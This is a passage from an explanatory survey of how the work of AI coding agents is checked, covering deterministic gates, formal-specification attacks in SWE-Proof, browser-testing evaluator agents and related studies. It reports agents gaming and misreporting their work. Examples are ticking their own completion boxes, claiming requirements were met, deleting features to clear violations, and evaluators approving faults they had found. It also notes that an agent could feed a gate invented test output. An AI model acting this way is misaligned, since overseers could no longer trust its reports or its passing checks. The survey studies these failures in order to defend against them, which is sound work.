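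Seven closeout gates examine a whole aggregate, a group of objects that the program treats as a unit, such as a booking and its payments. Among other things, they check that everything the specification requires exists. Suppose a cancelled lane should be offered to the next person on the waiting list, but the agent never connected the cancellation code to the waiting-list code. Both pieces of code might work, but customers would never get the offer. Chen and Cheng found a missing connection of this sort during their rebuilds.

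The last blocking gate applies 188 rules, most of which are the same for every use case. One forbids business code from calling `Instant.now()`, Java's command for reading the clock. The code must get the time from a separate component, which a test can set to exactly 25 hours before the booking. Otherwise the test result could depend on when the test runs.

Two further gates only warn. They flag overly detailed specifications and optional inputs that the code doesn't convert to a standard form. Chen and Cheng promote a warning gate to a blocking one after it has shown no false positives in use, so these two presumably haven't met that standard yet. The caution makes sense because no person judges the code during the repair loop, and a mistaken gate would make the agent rewrite correct code. When a blocking gate is wrong, the team must repair the gate and leave the code alone.

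After a failure, the agent receives the code that broke the rule, the rule itself and a pointer to the team's documentation. It fixes a batch of violations, and the earlier gates run again. auto_research stops after five submissions, whereas this loop stops and calls a person when the number of violations hasn't fallen for three rounds, so a long repair can continue while it is making progress.

### An extra field and a wrong number

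Suppose the pool's specification says that a cancellation produces a record called BookingCancelled, with a booking number, a time and a refund. The agent adds the customer's email address in case a later feature needs to send a confirmation. A structural gate compares the record with the specification, detects the extra field and blocks the change.

The gate is strict here because the system never deletes these records, which it replays to work out the current state of a booking. An unnecessary email address would therefore stay in the log permanently. An undeclared field elsewhere, for example in the reply to the app, only causes a warning. Extra behaviour can also block a change. If the agent gives the main booking object a public method for waiving fees that the specification doesn't mention, one of the 188 rules rejects the change.

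Suppose the specification itself is wrong. The model that drafts it copies a 48-hour limit from the pool's rules for birthday parties, and the person reviewing the draft doesn't notice. The linter passes the files because they all use the 48-hour limit. The agent writes code that refuses a refund to a customer who cancels 30 hours ahead, and a test that checks for the refusal. All 28 gates pass, and the customer doesn't get the 12-euro refund the pool owes.

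Researchers can attack a formal specification to expose mistakes, but Chen and Cheng leave it to people to judge whether it matches the world. In their project, the same person supplied the domain knowledge and made that judgement, which is convenient but makes it hard to spot a misunderstanding that affects both.

### Why add a review by several models

The gates can also miss errors that arise when the agent misreads a correct specification. Suppose the specification requires a refund of 12 euros, but the agent deducts a 2-euro fee and writes a test that expects 10. The gates check that the scenario has a test and that the test checks the right kind of outcome. They also look for named states and quoted text from the scenario, but a wrong number or date only causes a warning, so the mistaken refund could pass.

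Mutation testing, which makes small changes to the code to check whether the tests fail, wouldn't help. The project's tests caught 95% to 100% of such changes in the code they covered. A test that expects 10 euros can score very well on this measure, because it fails whenever the code stops returning 10.

For this reason, Chen and Cheng added an optional review in which three models from different companies compare the code with the intent of the specification. Another model settles their disagreements. The review can't block a change, because its verdict may vary on identical code and the agent then couldn't tell whether a repair had helped. Its findings go to a person instead. Chen and Cheng had used the review too little to evaluate it. Even a perfect review would probably miss the 48-hour limit, since it checks the code against the specification.

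### Do the gates reduce defects?

Chen and Cheng didn't build the same system without the gates and count its defects, so their project shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how much the gates help.

Their evidence is a before-and-after account. The project began with written instructions and sample code, but the same kinds of violation kept coming back. The team then added gates one by one, and these caught violations that the instructions hadn't prevented. This continued when they switched between Claude models, although they describe those trials as working rebuilds, not controlled comparisons.

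According to the logs, the gate with the 188 rules reported 216,148 violations in 5,807 recorded runs between 1 March and 16 August 2026. Most were repeats, because each run reports a violation again until the agent fixes it. Counting each rule once per file leaves 1,748. Six of the eight rules broken in the most places concern the team's conventions for tests, such as required annotations. Maintainers may care about these violations, but users of the software would rarely notice them.

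The closeout checks found more serious faults, including input that the program silently ignored and an error handler that could never run. The team wrote new gates for such faults, which is probably the best reason to think the gates prevent real defects. But there is no count of how many defects the gates prevented or how often they blocked sound code. The gates also cover only the server side, where field names and date formats diverged from those in the web interface while the tests on both sides kept passing.

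The gates also take a lot of work to build. The scripts and their tests total about 130,000 lines, more than five times the production code, though Chen and Cheng did not measure the effort. Chen's company sells training in these methods. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the gates and specifications aren't public.

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, ran an experiment with a comparison group. Three Claude models worked on 25 pull requests containing 31 planted defects, most of which broke a project's own rules. In half the runs the model reviewed the change alone, and in the other half it received findings from an automatic checker. The findings raised the share of runs with a successful repair from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, from 46% to 90% for the middle one and from 45% to 93% for the largest. An AI review by GitHub Copilot, without custom review instructions,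 made no significant difference to the two models tested with it.

These gains are large, but they come from defects that the checker already had rules to find, and Wynter's company sells the checker. The checker's findings also gave the agent the rule and the location of the violation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of enforcing a rule from the effect of explaining it.

Explaining rules to agents may not be enough. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real projects' instruction files for coding agents against the agents' later changes. On average, agents complied 59.8% of the time. They complied perfectly with at least half of the instructions but never followed many of the others. A team could save effort by writing gates mainly for the instructions that agents ignore.

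The same study suggests that gates written by a model, as Chen and Cheng's were, can be unreliable. Voria and colleagues had a model turn instructions into checking scripts, and only 62.9% of the instructions produced a script that passed their acceptance tests. They inspected 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that 67 did what the instruction asked. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction as the rule itself. These errors also make the 59.8% approximate. Chen and Cheng try to catch such mistakes by testing each gate on good and bad samples, but their audits still found gates that had stopped scanning some of the code.

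### Who may open the gate

A rule is weakly enforced if the agent itself can declare that it has complied. Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, argues that a gate should be a state machine outside the model, a separate program that records the current stage and allows only certain moves between stages. The agent can request the next stage, but only this program can move the project there.

Early versions of Moreira's own system fell short of this. The state machine would not advance until every requirement was ticked, but the agent ticked them itself. One stage required a table of review findings, and in the surviving project records its box was ticked but the table was almost always missing. Moreira calls such a gate "an instruction wearing the appearance of a lock". The newer version checks that the file exists, and it accepts that tests have passed only if a separate process observed them passing.

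Moreira's product for GitHub Copilot lost this protection because it could not run most of its checks outside the model. The model began to report that it had met the requirements, with nothing to contradict its reports. Moreira withdrew the product in May 2026. This is a single observation without a control, and the comparison between enforced and advisory gates remains untested. The argument doesn't depend much on the observation, though, because a check that the agent can overrule can't stop the agent.

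Strict gates need a reliable way to recognise good work. In 4 of 12 later projects, Moreira's gate failed to register tests that had passed. The agents worked around this by openly feeding it the real test output themselves, but a dishonest agent could have fed it invented output just as easily. Blocking the workaround without fixing how the gate detects passing tests would have left four finished projects stuck.

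Designers must also decide what happens when a gate crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that check an agent's actions before they are carried out, and if a gate crashes, the action goes ahead. Chen and Cheng count a gate that couldn't run as skipped and don't accept the build. For the pool's refunds, the stricter choice seems right, since delaying a release does less harm than sending money to the wrong people.

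### Rejecting the plausible wrong repair

Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, start from a rough description of a program, which they call a sketch, and improve it whenever an example exposes a missing rule. They give five rules for gates:

- Run every example chosen for the regression set, the collection that guards against old mistakes.
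- Report separately whether a repair failed to solve the problem or solved it in a forbidden way.
- Keep live language models out of the verdict.
- Link each failure to the rule, the example and the check behind it.
- Include at least one check that fails the wrong repair that previously looked plausible.

They illustrate the last rule with a program that recommends cats. An owner with an allergy wants a large, fluffy, affectionate cat. The program suggests a Persian, which passes a check for those three traits. The approved answer is a Siberian, which in this invented data has the same traits and also suits the allergy. Comparing the two answers exposes the mistake.

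The test for the pool's double refund likewise has to send both cancellations straight to the server. If the test only clicked "cancel" twice, an agent might pass it by disabling the button after the first click, even though two phones could still each send a request to the server.

Such a gate checks only the examples somebody chose. In one experiment, Castle and Rubeck built a program in three ways, and each version passed all eight approved examples. The versions passed 14, 16 and 17 of the 21 examples kept back for testing. An approved example can also be wrong, in which case the gate enforces the mistake, as it would with the 48-hour limit.

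The easiest way to remove a violation from a new feature is often to delete the feature. The checker in Wynter's experiment normally reports deleted files, and with that report turned on, the largest model removed a feature in none of 125 runs. With it turned off, the model did so in 17. For the mid-sized model, the number rose from 2 to 29. The report doesn't cover repairs that keep the file but remove the behaviour the pull request added, and agents made 21 of these in Python across the whole experiment.

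## Attacks on specifications, decided by a proof checker

Chen and Cheng's 28 gates can't detect whether a specification describes the right behavior. If the specification is written in a formal language, a program called a verifier can try to prove that the code meets it on every permitted input, including inputs no test would cover. But a proof doesn't expose mistakes in the specification itself. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that most work on verification checks code against a specification and offers little help in judging the specification.

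### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose an agent writes a specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the output is b, with n elements, the specification requires that

b[i] ≤ b[i+1] for every i from 0 to n − 2.

For the input [3, 1, 3], a correct program returns [1, 3, 3], which meets the condition. The empty list also meets it, because it has no neighbouring elements to compare. A program that always returns an empty list therefore passes verification. The verifier is correct to accept it, since the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

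Partial repairs leave smaller holes. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program can return [0, 0, 0]. If it must also contain the same set of values, [1, 1, 3] still passes. What closes the hole is a condition on how often each value occurs. With a as the input, it requires that

count(v, a) = count(v, b) for every value v.

Together with the ordering condition, this leaves exactly one acceptable output for each input.

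Each of these wrong programs is an attack on the specification, and the proof checker determines whether the attack succeeds. If the program verifies, the specification is too weak.

People make this kind of mistake too. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes groups of students who verified sorting programs. Every group with a consistent specification could prove that the output was sorted, but the groups struggled to prove that it contained the original elements. Three groups wrote contradictory conditions, which can be worse than weak ones. If no input can satisfy a program's preconditions, the verifier has nothing to check and accepts any program.

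In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications, many of them translated from other languages by models. They inspected a sample by hand and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some of these had lost conditions in translation, and others came from human-written specifications that were already incomplete.

A model that sees the code while writing the specification can also copy the code's mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,403 C programs with their written requirements, without saying that 903 of the programs were wrong. A good specification should make a wrong program fail verification, but some passed, either because the specification was too weak or because it described the bug as correct behaviour. More elaborate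 prompts didn't fully solve the problem.

### How SWE-Proof attacks a specification

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) made such attacks part of a pipeline. They started with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with the developers' fix and a set of held-out tests, and later added 266 larger tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each task, agents wrote four specifications, one in structured English and one in each of three formal languages (Nagini, Velvet and Lean), for a total of 3,064 candidates.

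The agent that drafts a formal specification has access to everything, including the developers' fix and the tests. It also writes a reference program that should pass verification and a copy of the original bug that should fail it. Verifying every function that a fix calls would take too much work, so the agent describes unchanged functions with axioms, which are statements that the verifier accepts without proof. For example, an axiom might state that a deletion function never returns a negative count.

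Other agents, which don't see the developers' fix, then try to break the result in three ways:

- They write a wrong program that verifies. The verifier decides whether it gets through, and the task's tests decide whether it is really wrong.
- They look for an input that makes an axiom false. Running the real function on that input settles the matter.
- They describe a scenario that the specification gets wrong, such as one where it permits something the issue forbids. They can test such a claim against the repository or its tests.

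An attacker's opinion that a specification is weak doesn't count. In auto_research, by contrast, the reviewer could block a sound tool simply by objecting to it. In SWE-Proof, an unfounded objection of the first two sorts wastes little more than a run of the verifier or the real function. When an attack succeeds, the specification goes back for revision, and the attack becomes a permanent test.

### Twenty attacks on a one-line fix

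One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. When a program deletes an object from the database, Django should also clear the identifier of the copy in memory. A faster route for deleting simple objects skipped this step, and the developers fixed it with one line of code.

An early Nagini specification of the fix accepted two incorrect programs. One read the database's own count of deletions before deleting the object. The other ignored the count that the deletion returned and read the count from the database afterwards. In practice, both would need an extra database query, which the fast route doesn't allow. The team rewrote the specification so that the code had no permission to read the database's records, instead of adding a clause against each program. This change also rules out similar tricks.

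Attackers then submitted 20 programs against the new version. The verifier rejected 18 and accepted one, and the last used a construction that the tools couldn't translate. The accepted program cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the database rejected the deletion. When the team turned this program into a patch, it passed all 41 of the task's tests, so the specification correctly allowed it. The team also turned one of the rejected programs into a patch, which failed a test requiring exactly one query.

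Running the tests matters because many programs that verify are correct. An attacker that reported each of these as a hole in the specification would cause many false rejections, as an overzealous reviewer does.

### The thirteen checks

A specification enters the benchmark only after thirteen checks, which include the results of the attacks.

| Check | What it requires | Applied | Inapplicable |
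|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The reference program verifies | 2,233 | 784 |
| Discrimination | The original bug fails verification | 2,233 | 775 |
| Agreement with the fix | A program that mirrors the developers' fix verifies, and the bug still fails | 2,233 | 768 |
| Mutation | The verifier rejects at least 80% of small changes to the reference program | 2,133 | 882 |
| Labelled programs | Right programs verify and wrong ones fail | 2,231 | 784 |
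| Resolution | The matching Python patch passes the held-out tests | 3,001 | 5 |
| Axioms | The real functions behave as the axioms state | 1,896 | 1,127 |
| Conformance | The reference program and the repaired code agree on generated inputs | 2,093 | 934 |
| Task identity | The original task is unchanged | 3,016 | 0 |
| Hygiene | The files contain no forbidden shortcuts, such as unfinished proofs | 3,000 | 3 |
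| Disclosure | The specification doesn't give away the fix | 2,930 | 10 |
| Correspondence | An auditor finds no unjustified step between the reference program and the patch | 3,000 | 2 |
| Attacker panel | Attackers find no remaining weakness | 3,002 | 0 |

The verifier proves properties of a reference program written in its own language, not of the Python patch, so several checks use comparison and audit to connect the two. The conformance check compared them on about 188 million inputs and found no disagreement. For Velvet and Lean, however, it had to run a Python translation of the reference program, which Ma and colleagues call the weakest link in their guarantee.

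The team records a check with nothing to examine as inapplicable, with a reason, rather than as passed. For example, a specification without axioms can't contain a false one, and a fix that only assigns a value has no operations to mutate. The other checks then decide whether the specification is accepted, and it can't be accepted if every check is inapplicable. Recording these cases as passes would have added 1,127 successes to the axiom check without testing anything. The "applied" column still seems to overstate how often that check tested anything, since 815 of its 1,893 recorded runs found no axioms to test.

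The team admitted 2,996 of the 3,064 candidates. All 68 refusals came from the larger tasks, and 66 of them involved 22 fixes that didn't change the values the code computes, such as renaming a function. A specification of those values can't distinguish the fixed program from the broken one.

In the final audit of 3,002 candidates, the attackers who wrote wrong programs broke two specifications and reached no conclusion on two others. The team released none of these four. The number is low mostly because of earlier repairs, but Ma and colleagues don't report how many specifications needed them. The permanent tests include 15,628 wrong programs, most of which they describe as left over from attacks that once worked. If so, the early drafts had many flaws.

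### How a model did on the finished tasks

Ma and colleagues gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, then a frontier model, with different amounts of help. The table shows the share of its patches that passed the held-out tests. Ranges span the results for the three formal languages.

| Help for the agent | 500 smaller tasks | 242 larger tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| A verifier, with a request to write its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 49.2–50.8% |
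| The location of the fix | 88.2% | 61.2% |
| A verifier and the benchmark's formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 55.8–59.9% |
| The benchmark's prose specification | 97.8% | 73.1% |

On the smaller tasks, a correct formal specification helped a lot. Some of the gain came because a specification also shows where the fix belongs. Formal specifications added 6.9 points on average compared with giving the agent only the location, although the difference was about four points in repeated runs with Nagini. On the larger tasks, they didn't help. Ma and colleagues suggest that a specification of the central behaviour drew the agent's attention away from the rest of a large change.

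Asking the agent to write its own specification didn't help on the smaller tasks and lowered scores by about ten points on the larger ones. The agent had more trouble writing good specifications than proving that programs met them. In a separate test on the smaller tasks, it had to write only a specification and a program that met it. In each of four runs with Nagini, at least 499 of 500 programs verified, but a panel of AI judges accepted only about half of the specifications. Across the three languages, the judges accepted 56%. The rejected specifications usually covered only part of what the issue required.

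In one task, an extremely large year crashed Django's date form. The agent extended an existing error handler to catch the crash. The agent's specification had two outcomes, a valid date or a fallback, and its program passed verification on the first attempt. But for such a year the held-out tests require the fallback "0-0-0", which the form then rejects as invalid, and the agent's patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The specification didn't describe the fallback text, so it allowed both answers, and no further proof could have revealed the difference.

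The judges caught the same omission in a specification from another run. They could run the verifier to test for weak conditions and the real code to test axioms, but they had to use their own judgement to decide whether a specification covered everything the issue required. They could also see the developers' fix, which a reviewer of new software would not have. Even so, the three judges disagreed on 18% of the specifications written in Nagini.

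Tests also miss some differences in behavior. An auditor checked the patches that the agent wrote without help on the smaller tasks, looking for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. A difference counted only if a new test failed on the agent's patch and passed on the developers' fix. The auditor found such differences in 134 of the 425 patches that had passed the held-out tests (31.5%).

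### Prose specifications

Most specifications for coding agents are written in prose, where attackers can still find problems but often can't prove them. An essay published by O'Reilly recommends giving a draft specification to a second agent and asking how a program could meet the written criteria and still defeat their purpose, which is the same attack as in the empty-list example. Everyone will see the problem if the agent objects that an empty list counts as sorted, but if it objects that "refund promptly" could mean a minute or a week, somebody has to decide, because a second model's opinion doesn't settle the question.

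A team can at least have that discussion before anyone writes code. Aviator's *What if Code Review Happened Before the Code was Written?* describes a trial of this approach on one feature, a settings system for the company's own product. Aviator sells review tools, so it has an interest in the result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, questioned the team and then drafted the specification. When the team reviewed the draft, they found a missing user interface requirement, a vaguely defined feature and a reference to a database table that didn't exist. They agreed on 65 checkable items.

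An agent wrote about 6,000 lines of code in five hours. A second agent took six minutes to check the code against the 65 items and reported that 60 passed, four failed and one passed in part. Human reviewers then left 38 comments, 13 of them about style. They found few bugs, the most serious being an editor that showed out-of-date content.

The specification took two days of team time. Aviator argues that this saved rework, which is plausible for the missing requirement, but the trial had no comparison group. The company also doesn't report whether anyone checked the second agent's 60 passes. Aviator says that meeting the agreed criteria should be enough to merge the code, but the reviewers' comments suggest that the criteria in this trial left out things the team cared about.

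In a more direct comparison, SWE-Proof's prose specifications raised the pass rate more than its formal ones did, especially on the larger tasks. The prose specifications also tended to cover more, because it takes almost no effort to state in English that other features must keep working, whereas a formal specification would have to model those features.

On the smaller tasks, the prose group's score fell from 97.8% to 80.0% when an auditor searched for counterexamples. The formal groups' average fell from 95.1% to 94.2% when their programs also had to pass verification and match their patches. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests. But the two groups faced different checks, and nobody ran the counterexample search on the patches whose programs had passed verification. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the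 gap in a similar comparison doesn't show prose to be weaker.

A formal language doesn't help much if the specification is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that HoarePrompt, a method that reasons step by step about code in ordinary language, predicted whether a program met its requirement better than their AI-written formal specifications did.

### What the user wanted

All of SWE-Proof's checks treat the developers' fix and its tests as correct, but these may differ from what the user asked for. In one issue, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn complained that a function returned probability thresholds above 1, and suggested capping them at 1. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity. The tests require that value, so the benchmark's specification does too, and it rejects a program that caps the thresholds at 1. The developers had good technical reasons for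 their choice, but a verifier can't determine which behavior is right.

New features don't have a fix to compare with. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, an account from the software company Salesforce, Pandey gives a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong. An agent misreads an ambiguous requirement early on, and all its later work follows from the misreading. The code builds, the tests pass, the reviewer approves the change and the team merges it. Every check in the example behaves as the checks in real pipelines do.

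Salesforce makes agents list their open questions before they write code. Agents answer what they can from the repository, such as whether a component already exists, and people decide the rest. A separate agent, called the Skeptic, then attacks the plan by looking for components that don't exist and missing tests.

The company tried this on a control that unlinks a property from its data. A person had to decide only whether unlinking should clear the whole value or keep the part that didn't come from the data. The team chose to clear everything, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the draft and the tests before coding continued. The final adversarial review required no changes. That may mean the work was good or that the review missed something, and Pandey gives no later defect count that would help to tell which.

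At the swimming pool, an attacker who has the manager's request could catch the mistaken 48-hour limit, because the request says 24 hours. The verifier could then show that the specification denies a refund to someone who cancels 30 hours ahead. The gap about gift vouchers would remain, because a specification that refunds them in cash and one that issues new vouchers could both survive every attack.

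## Agents that test a running application against an agreed plan

A web application can compile, pass its unit tests and get through code review, and still have a button that does nothing when someone clicks it. *Harness design for long-running application development*, published in March 2026 by Prithvi Rajasekaran of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that builds a whole web application from a prompt of one to four sentences. One agent in the system only tests, clicking through the running application in a browser.

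### Three agents and a contract

A planner expands the prompt into a product specification. A generator then builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and an evaluator tests the result of each sprint.

Rajasekaran told the planner to be ambitious about what the product should do but to leave out fine technical detail. If the planner chose the wrong database layout at the start, every later sprint would build on the mistake. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees, describes this problem in an earlier system. Its first agent could list hundreds of features, and later sessions then had to carry out that agent's mistaken design decisions.

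A broad specification is hard to test, though. A tester who reads "Customers can cancel a booking" doesn't know what to click or what should happen next. So before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to check that it works. The evaluator can object that the plan is too large, that a test is weak or that an edge case is missing. The two agents exchange files until they reach an agreement, which Rajasekaran calls a sprint contract. The generator writes code only after that. For the swimming pool, the contract might require that a customer who cancels 25 hours ahead sees a refund of 12 euros, and still sees it after reloading the page. Real contracts were long, and the one for a sprint that built a game level editor had 27 criteria.

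The evaluator tests the finished sprint with Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser from a program. It clicks through the pages as a user would and checks the server's responses and the contents of the database. It then scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A sprint that falls below the hard threshold for any of these goes back to the generator with a list of faults, so an attractive design can't make up for a broken feature. Although the thresholds are fixed, a model assigns the scores, so the gate's strictness depends on that model's judgement.

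There is little evidence on the contracts by themselves. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) tried them on five tasks. In one, the review showed that the plan for a blog post had left out the charts. In another, the agents still disagreed after three rounds and the system went ahead anyway. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) uses contracts for mathematical proofs, and its coordinating agent is not allowed to question the evaluator's verdict or ask for another attempt.

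A contract also can't correct the planner's mistakes. Nobody confirms the specification with the person who wrote the prompt. A planner working for the pool would therefore decide by itself whether gift vouchers can be exchanged for cash, and the evaluator would enforce that decision.

### Two versions of a game maker

Rajasekaran asked a single agent and the three-agent system, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The program was to include editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the games.

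The single agent finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the characters appeared on the screen and no key moved them, because the code connecting them to the game engine was broken. The three-agent system took six hours and cost $200. Its planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, including music and an AI assistant for designing levels. Rajasekaran could play the resulting game, although the character sank into a platform after jumping on it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked progress through a level.

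The evaluator had found faults that would have annoyed any user:

- A tool for filling a rectangle with tiles only placed tiles where the drag began and ended.
- The delete key didn't remove a selected character, because the code waited for two selections and a click made only one.
- The server rejected requests to reorder the frames of an animation, because it tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number.

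AI Engineer reports that the last of these had passed the unit tests. The evaluator also traced faults to their causes in the code, so the generator could fix them without much investigation.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the evaluator than it seems, because the larger system also had a planner and 22 times the budget. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best program, or given it a longer run with orders to play the game before stopping. Each system was run only once, and the person who designed the larger one judged both results. Rajasekaran's view that the second program was more polished is a matter of taste, but the dead keyboard is an objective fault that ten seconds of play would reveal.

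### Finding a fault and approving it anyway

Rajasekaran separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. Separation alone didn't solve the problem, because the evaluator is also a language model and tends to rate other models' output generously.

In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. More testing wouldn't have prevented these false acceptances, because the tests had already found the faults and only the decision was wrong. The evaluator also tried the obvious path through a feature and rarely the edge cases, so it missed subtler bugs.

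To fix this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with, and rewrote the prompt to address them. The grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly. Nobody planted defects to measure how many it missed. The tuning relied on one person's judgement, and the same person then assessed the finished programs.

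An earlier experiment with web page design suggests that such an evaluator's scores can differ from its author's taste. Scores generally rose from one version of a page to the next, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs, which began to look alike when the prompt said that the best designs are "museum quality".

The evaluator in Harnessa, an independent open-source imitation of the system, was lenient too. Harnessa's developer gave five programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of three, all running Claude Sonnet 4, and compared one run of each. The team passed four tasks and the single agent three, but the team took 1.8 times as long. However, an evaluator decided what passed, and on one task it gave both versions 8 out of 10 for functionality, above the threshold of 6, although 11 of their 22 tests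 had failed. An earlier run was wrongly failed even though the generator had fixed the bug and all 14 tests passed, because the evaluator's reply was so wordy that the software couldn't extract a verdict from it.

A simple way to keep an evaluator from scoring too generously is to add a deterministic gate that caps the functionality score whenever a required test fails. With that gate, neither version in that project would have passed, whatever the evaluator thought of it, because both failed required tests.

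### Fewer checks for a stronger model

The system was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran began removing parts to see which ones still mattered. Removing many at once made the results worse without showing why, so Rajasekaran switched to removing one at a time. During this work Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which made the sprints unnecessary because it could build coherently for two hours without having the work divided up. The evaluator now tested the whole program at the end.

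Developers add each check on the assumption that the builder can't be trusted with something. Opus 4.5 was working at the edge of its ability, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout the build. Opus 4.6 handled many of the same features reliably, so checking those added expense with little benefit. Suppose a round of testing costs $3.50. If half the rounds find a serious fault, each fault costs $7 to find. If only one round in 20 does, each costs $70, and it may be cheaper to test once at the end. But a fault found late may have other code built on top of it.

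Rajasekaran tried the simpler system on a music production program that runs in the browser. The run took nearly four hours and cost $124.70.

| Phase | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | $0.46 |
| First build | 127 | $71.08 |
| First test | 9 | $3.24 |
| Second build | 62 | $36.89 |
| Second test | 7 | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 | $5.88 |
| Third test | 10 | $4.06 |

In its first test, the evaluator found that the stronger model had still built several central features only for show. Users couldn't move clips of music along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels, though the specification asked for both. In the second test, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

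The three tests cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The two builds that followed a failed test cost another $42.77. Together that is 43% of the total, which is a fairer measure of what checking costs, because finding a fault is only useful if someone repairs it.

The evaluator also couldn't hear. It could set a tempo, lay down a melody and confirm that the controls worked, but it couldn't judge whether the music was good. According to AI Engineer, the people who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

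### How many bugs a browser agent finds

Anthropic didn't measure its evaluator's miss rate, but other researchers have tested similar agents. For *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 100 web applications built by AI. People wrote a checklist for each application and recorded which items failed. Agents then wrote their own checklist for each application from the original request and tested the application against it. These agents used the Claude Agent SDK and Playwright, as Rajasekaran's evaluator did.

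Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the game maker, found only 16.5% of the faults, and only 33% of the failures it reported were real. GPT-5.1 had the highest detection rate of the ten models, at 33.3%.

The checklists were part of the trouble, because those written by Opus 4.5 covered 83% of the items about basic functions but only half of those about constraints, such as a rule that two people can't book the same room for overlapping times. The pool's double refund breaks this kind of rule. Agents also tended to pass an item when they saw no clear sign of failure, and they sometimes mistook a slow page for a broken one.

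When Kong and colleagues supplied the human checklists, all the models they compared did notably better, and GPT-5.1 found 63.4% of the faults. This result supports settling the criteria before testing, but also suggests that a contract written entirely by agents will have gaps. The results may understate what a good evaluator can do, since nobody tuned these agents over several rounds and the models are about a year old. The scoring also gave no credit for real bugs that the human checklists had missed.

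Agents do much better when someone else has decided exactly what to test. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 run prepared tests of about six steps each, and people judged 300 of the runs. The agent's verdict matched theirs in 87.7% of those runs. Of the 62 runs that people judged as failures, the agent passed seven (11%) and gave partial credit to another seven. It failed only four of the 212 that people passed. *WebUIProof* (2026) found agreement of around 80% on 100 samples, and higher agreement when the agent could take more steps.

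These tests were also easier than real use. Nukrai and colleagues excluded anything that required dragging or hovering, because their agent could only click and type. The game maker's broken fill tool and the music program's immovable clips both involved dragging, so these tests would have missed them. When people couldn't judge a run from the screenshots and had to open the application themselves, the agent agreed with them in only 15 of 39 runs.

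### A tester that sees only the instructions

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a pipeline that separates the tester from the builder more strictly. It ran on two products for cryptocurrency markets, one that executes trading strategies and one that looks for trading signals. Agents try out each product as a customer would, file the problems they find, fix them and merge the fixes without needing a person to approve each change.

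Roy illustrates the need for a separate tester with the example of a service that tries out trading strategies on past prices. An agent wrote the service and 38 unit tests, all of which passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a request. The agent had never connected the price data, so the service accepted every job but couldn't complete any of them.

The pipeline's user acceptance gate has three steps:

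1. The agent that built the feature writes a test card, which lists exact commands and the exact output that each should produce. At least one command must give the program bad input, which it should reject.
2. A new agent follows the card in a clean copy of the project. It sees no code, no description of the task and no earlier conversation, and its instructions are to prove that the feature doesn't work.
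3. The agent that built the feature runs a file comparison to check that the tester hasn't changed any of the product's files. The tester must also supply the raw output of every step. Saying "it worked" counts as a failure.

The tester is deliberately the weakest model available. A strong model might guess what an unclear instruction means and get the feature working anyway, whereas a weak one gets stuck, as a customer might. In Anthropic's approach, by contrast, the tester must be capable enough to look for problems that nobody described. A weak tester with a fixed card will rarely find such problems, but it also has little room to dismiss a failure, because the output either matches the card or doesn't.

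The card is the weak point. The builder writes it without first negotiating it with an evaluator, so it can repeat the builder's misreading of the task, as any test by the coding agent can. The gate can also let a feature through untested, because when a card's instructions are too ambiguous for the tester to run, the pipeline logs the problem but doesn't block the change.

The gate would probably have stopped the service that failed every job, since any card written in good faith would have required starting the service. Roy doesn't claim to have measured the gate's benefit, and lists it, along with the advantage of using a weak model, among four hypotheses for others to test.

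### Panels of three models

For questions that need judgement, such as whether a design is sound, the Kitchen Loop has three models from different companies review the same work separately. A finding that all three report counts as confirmed. If two report it, it is a majority finding, and the pipeline treats it as likely and gives it priority. If only one reports it, it is a solo finding and goes to a person.

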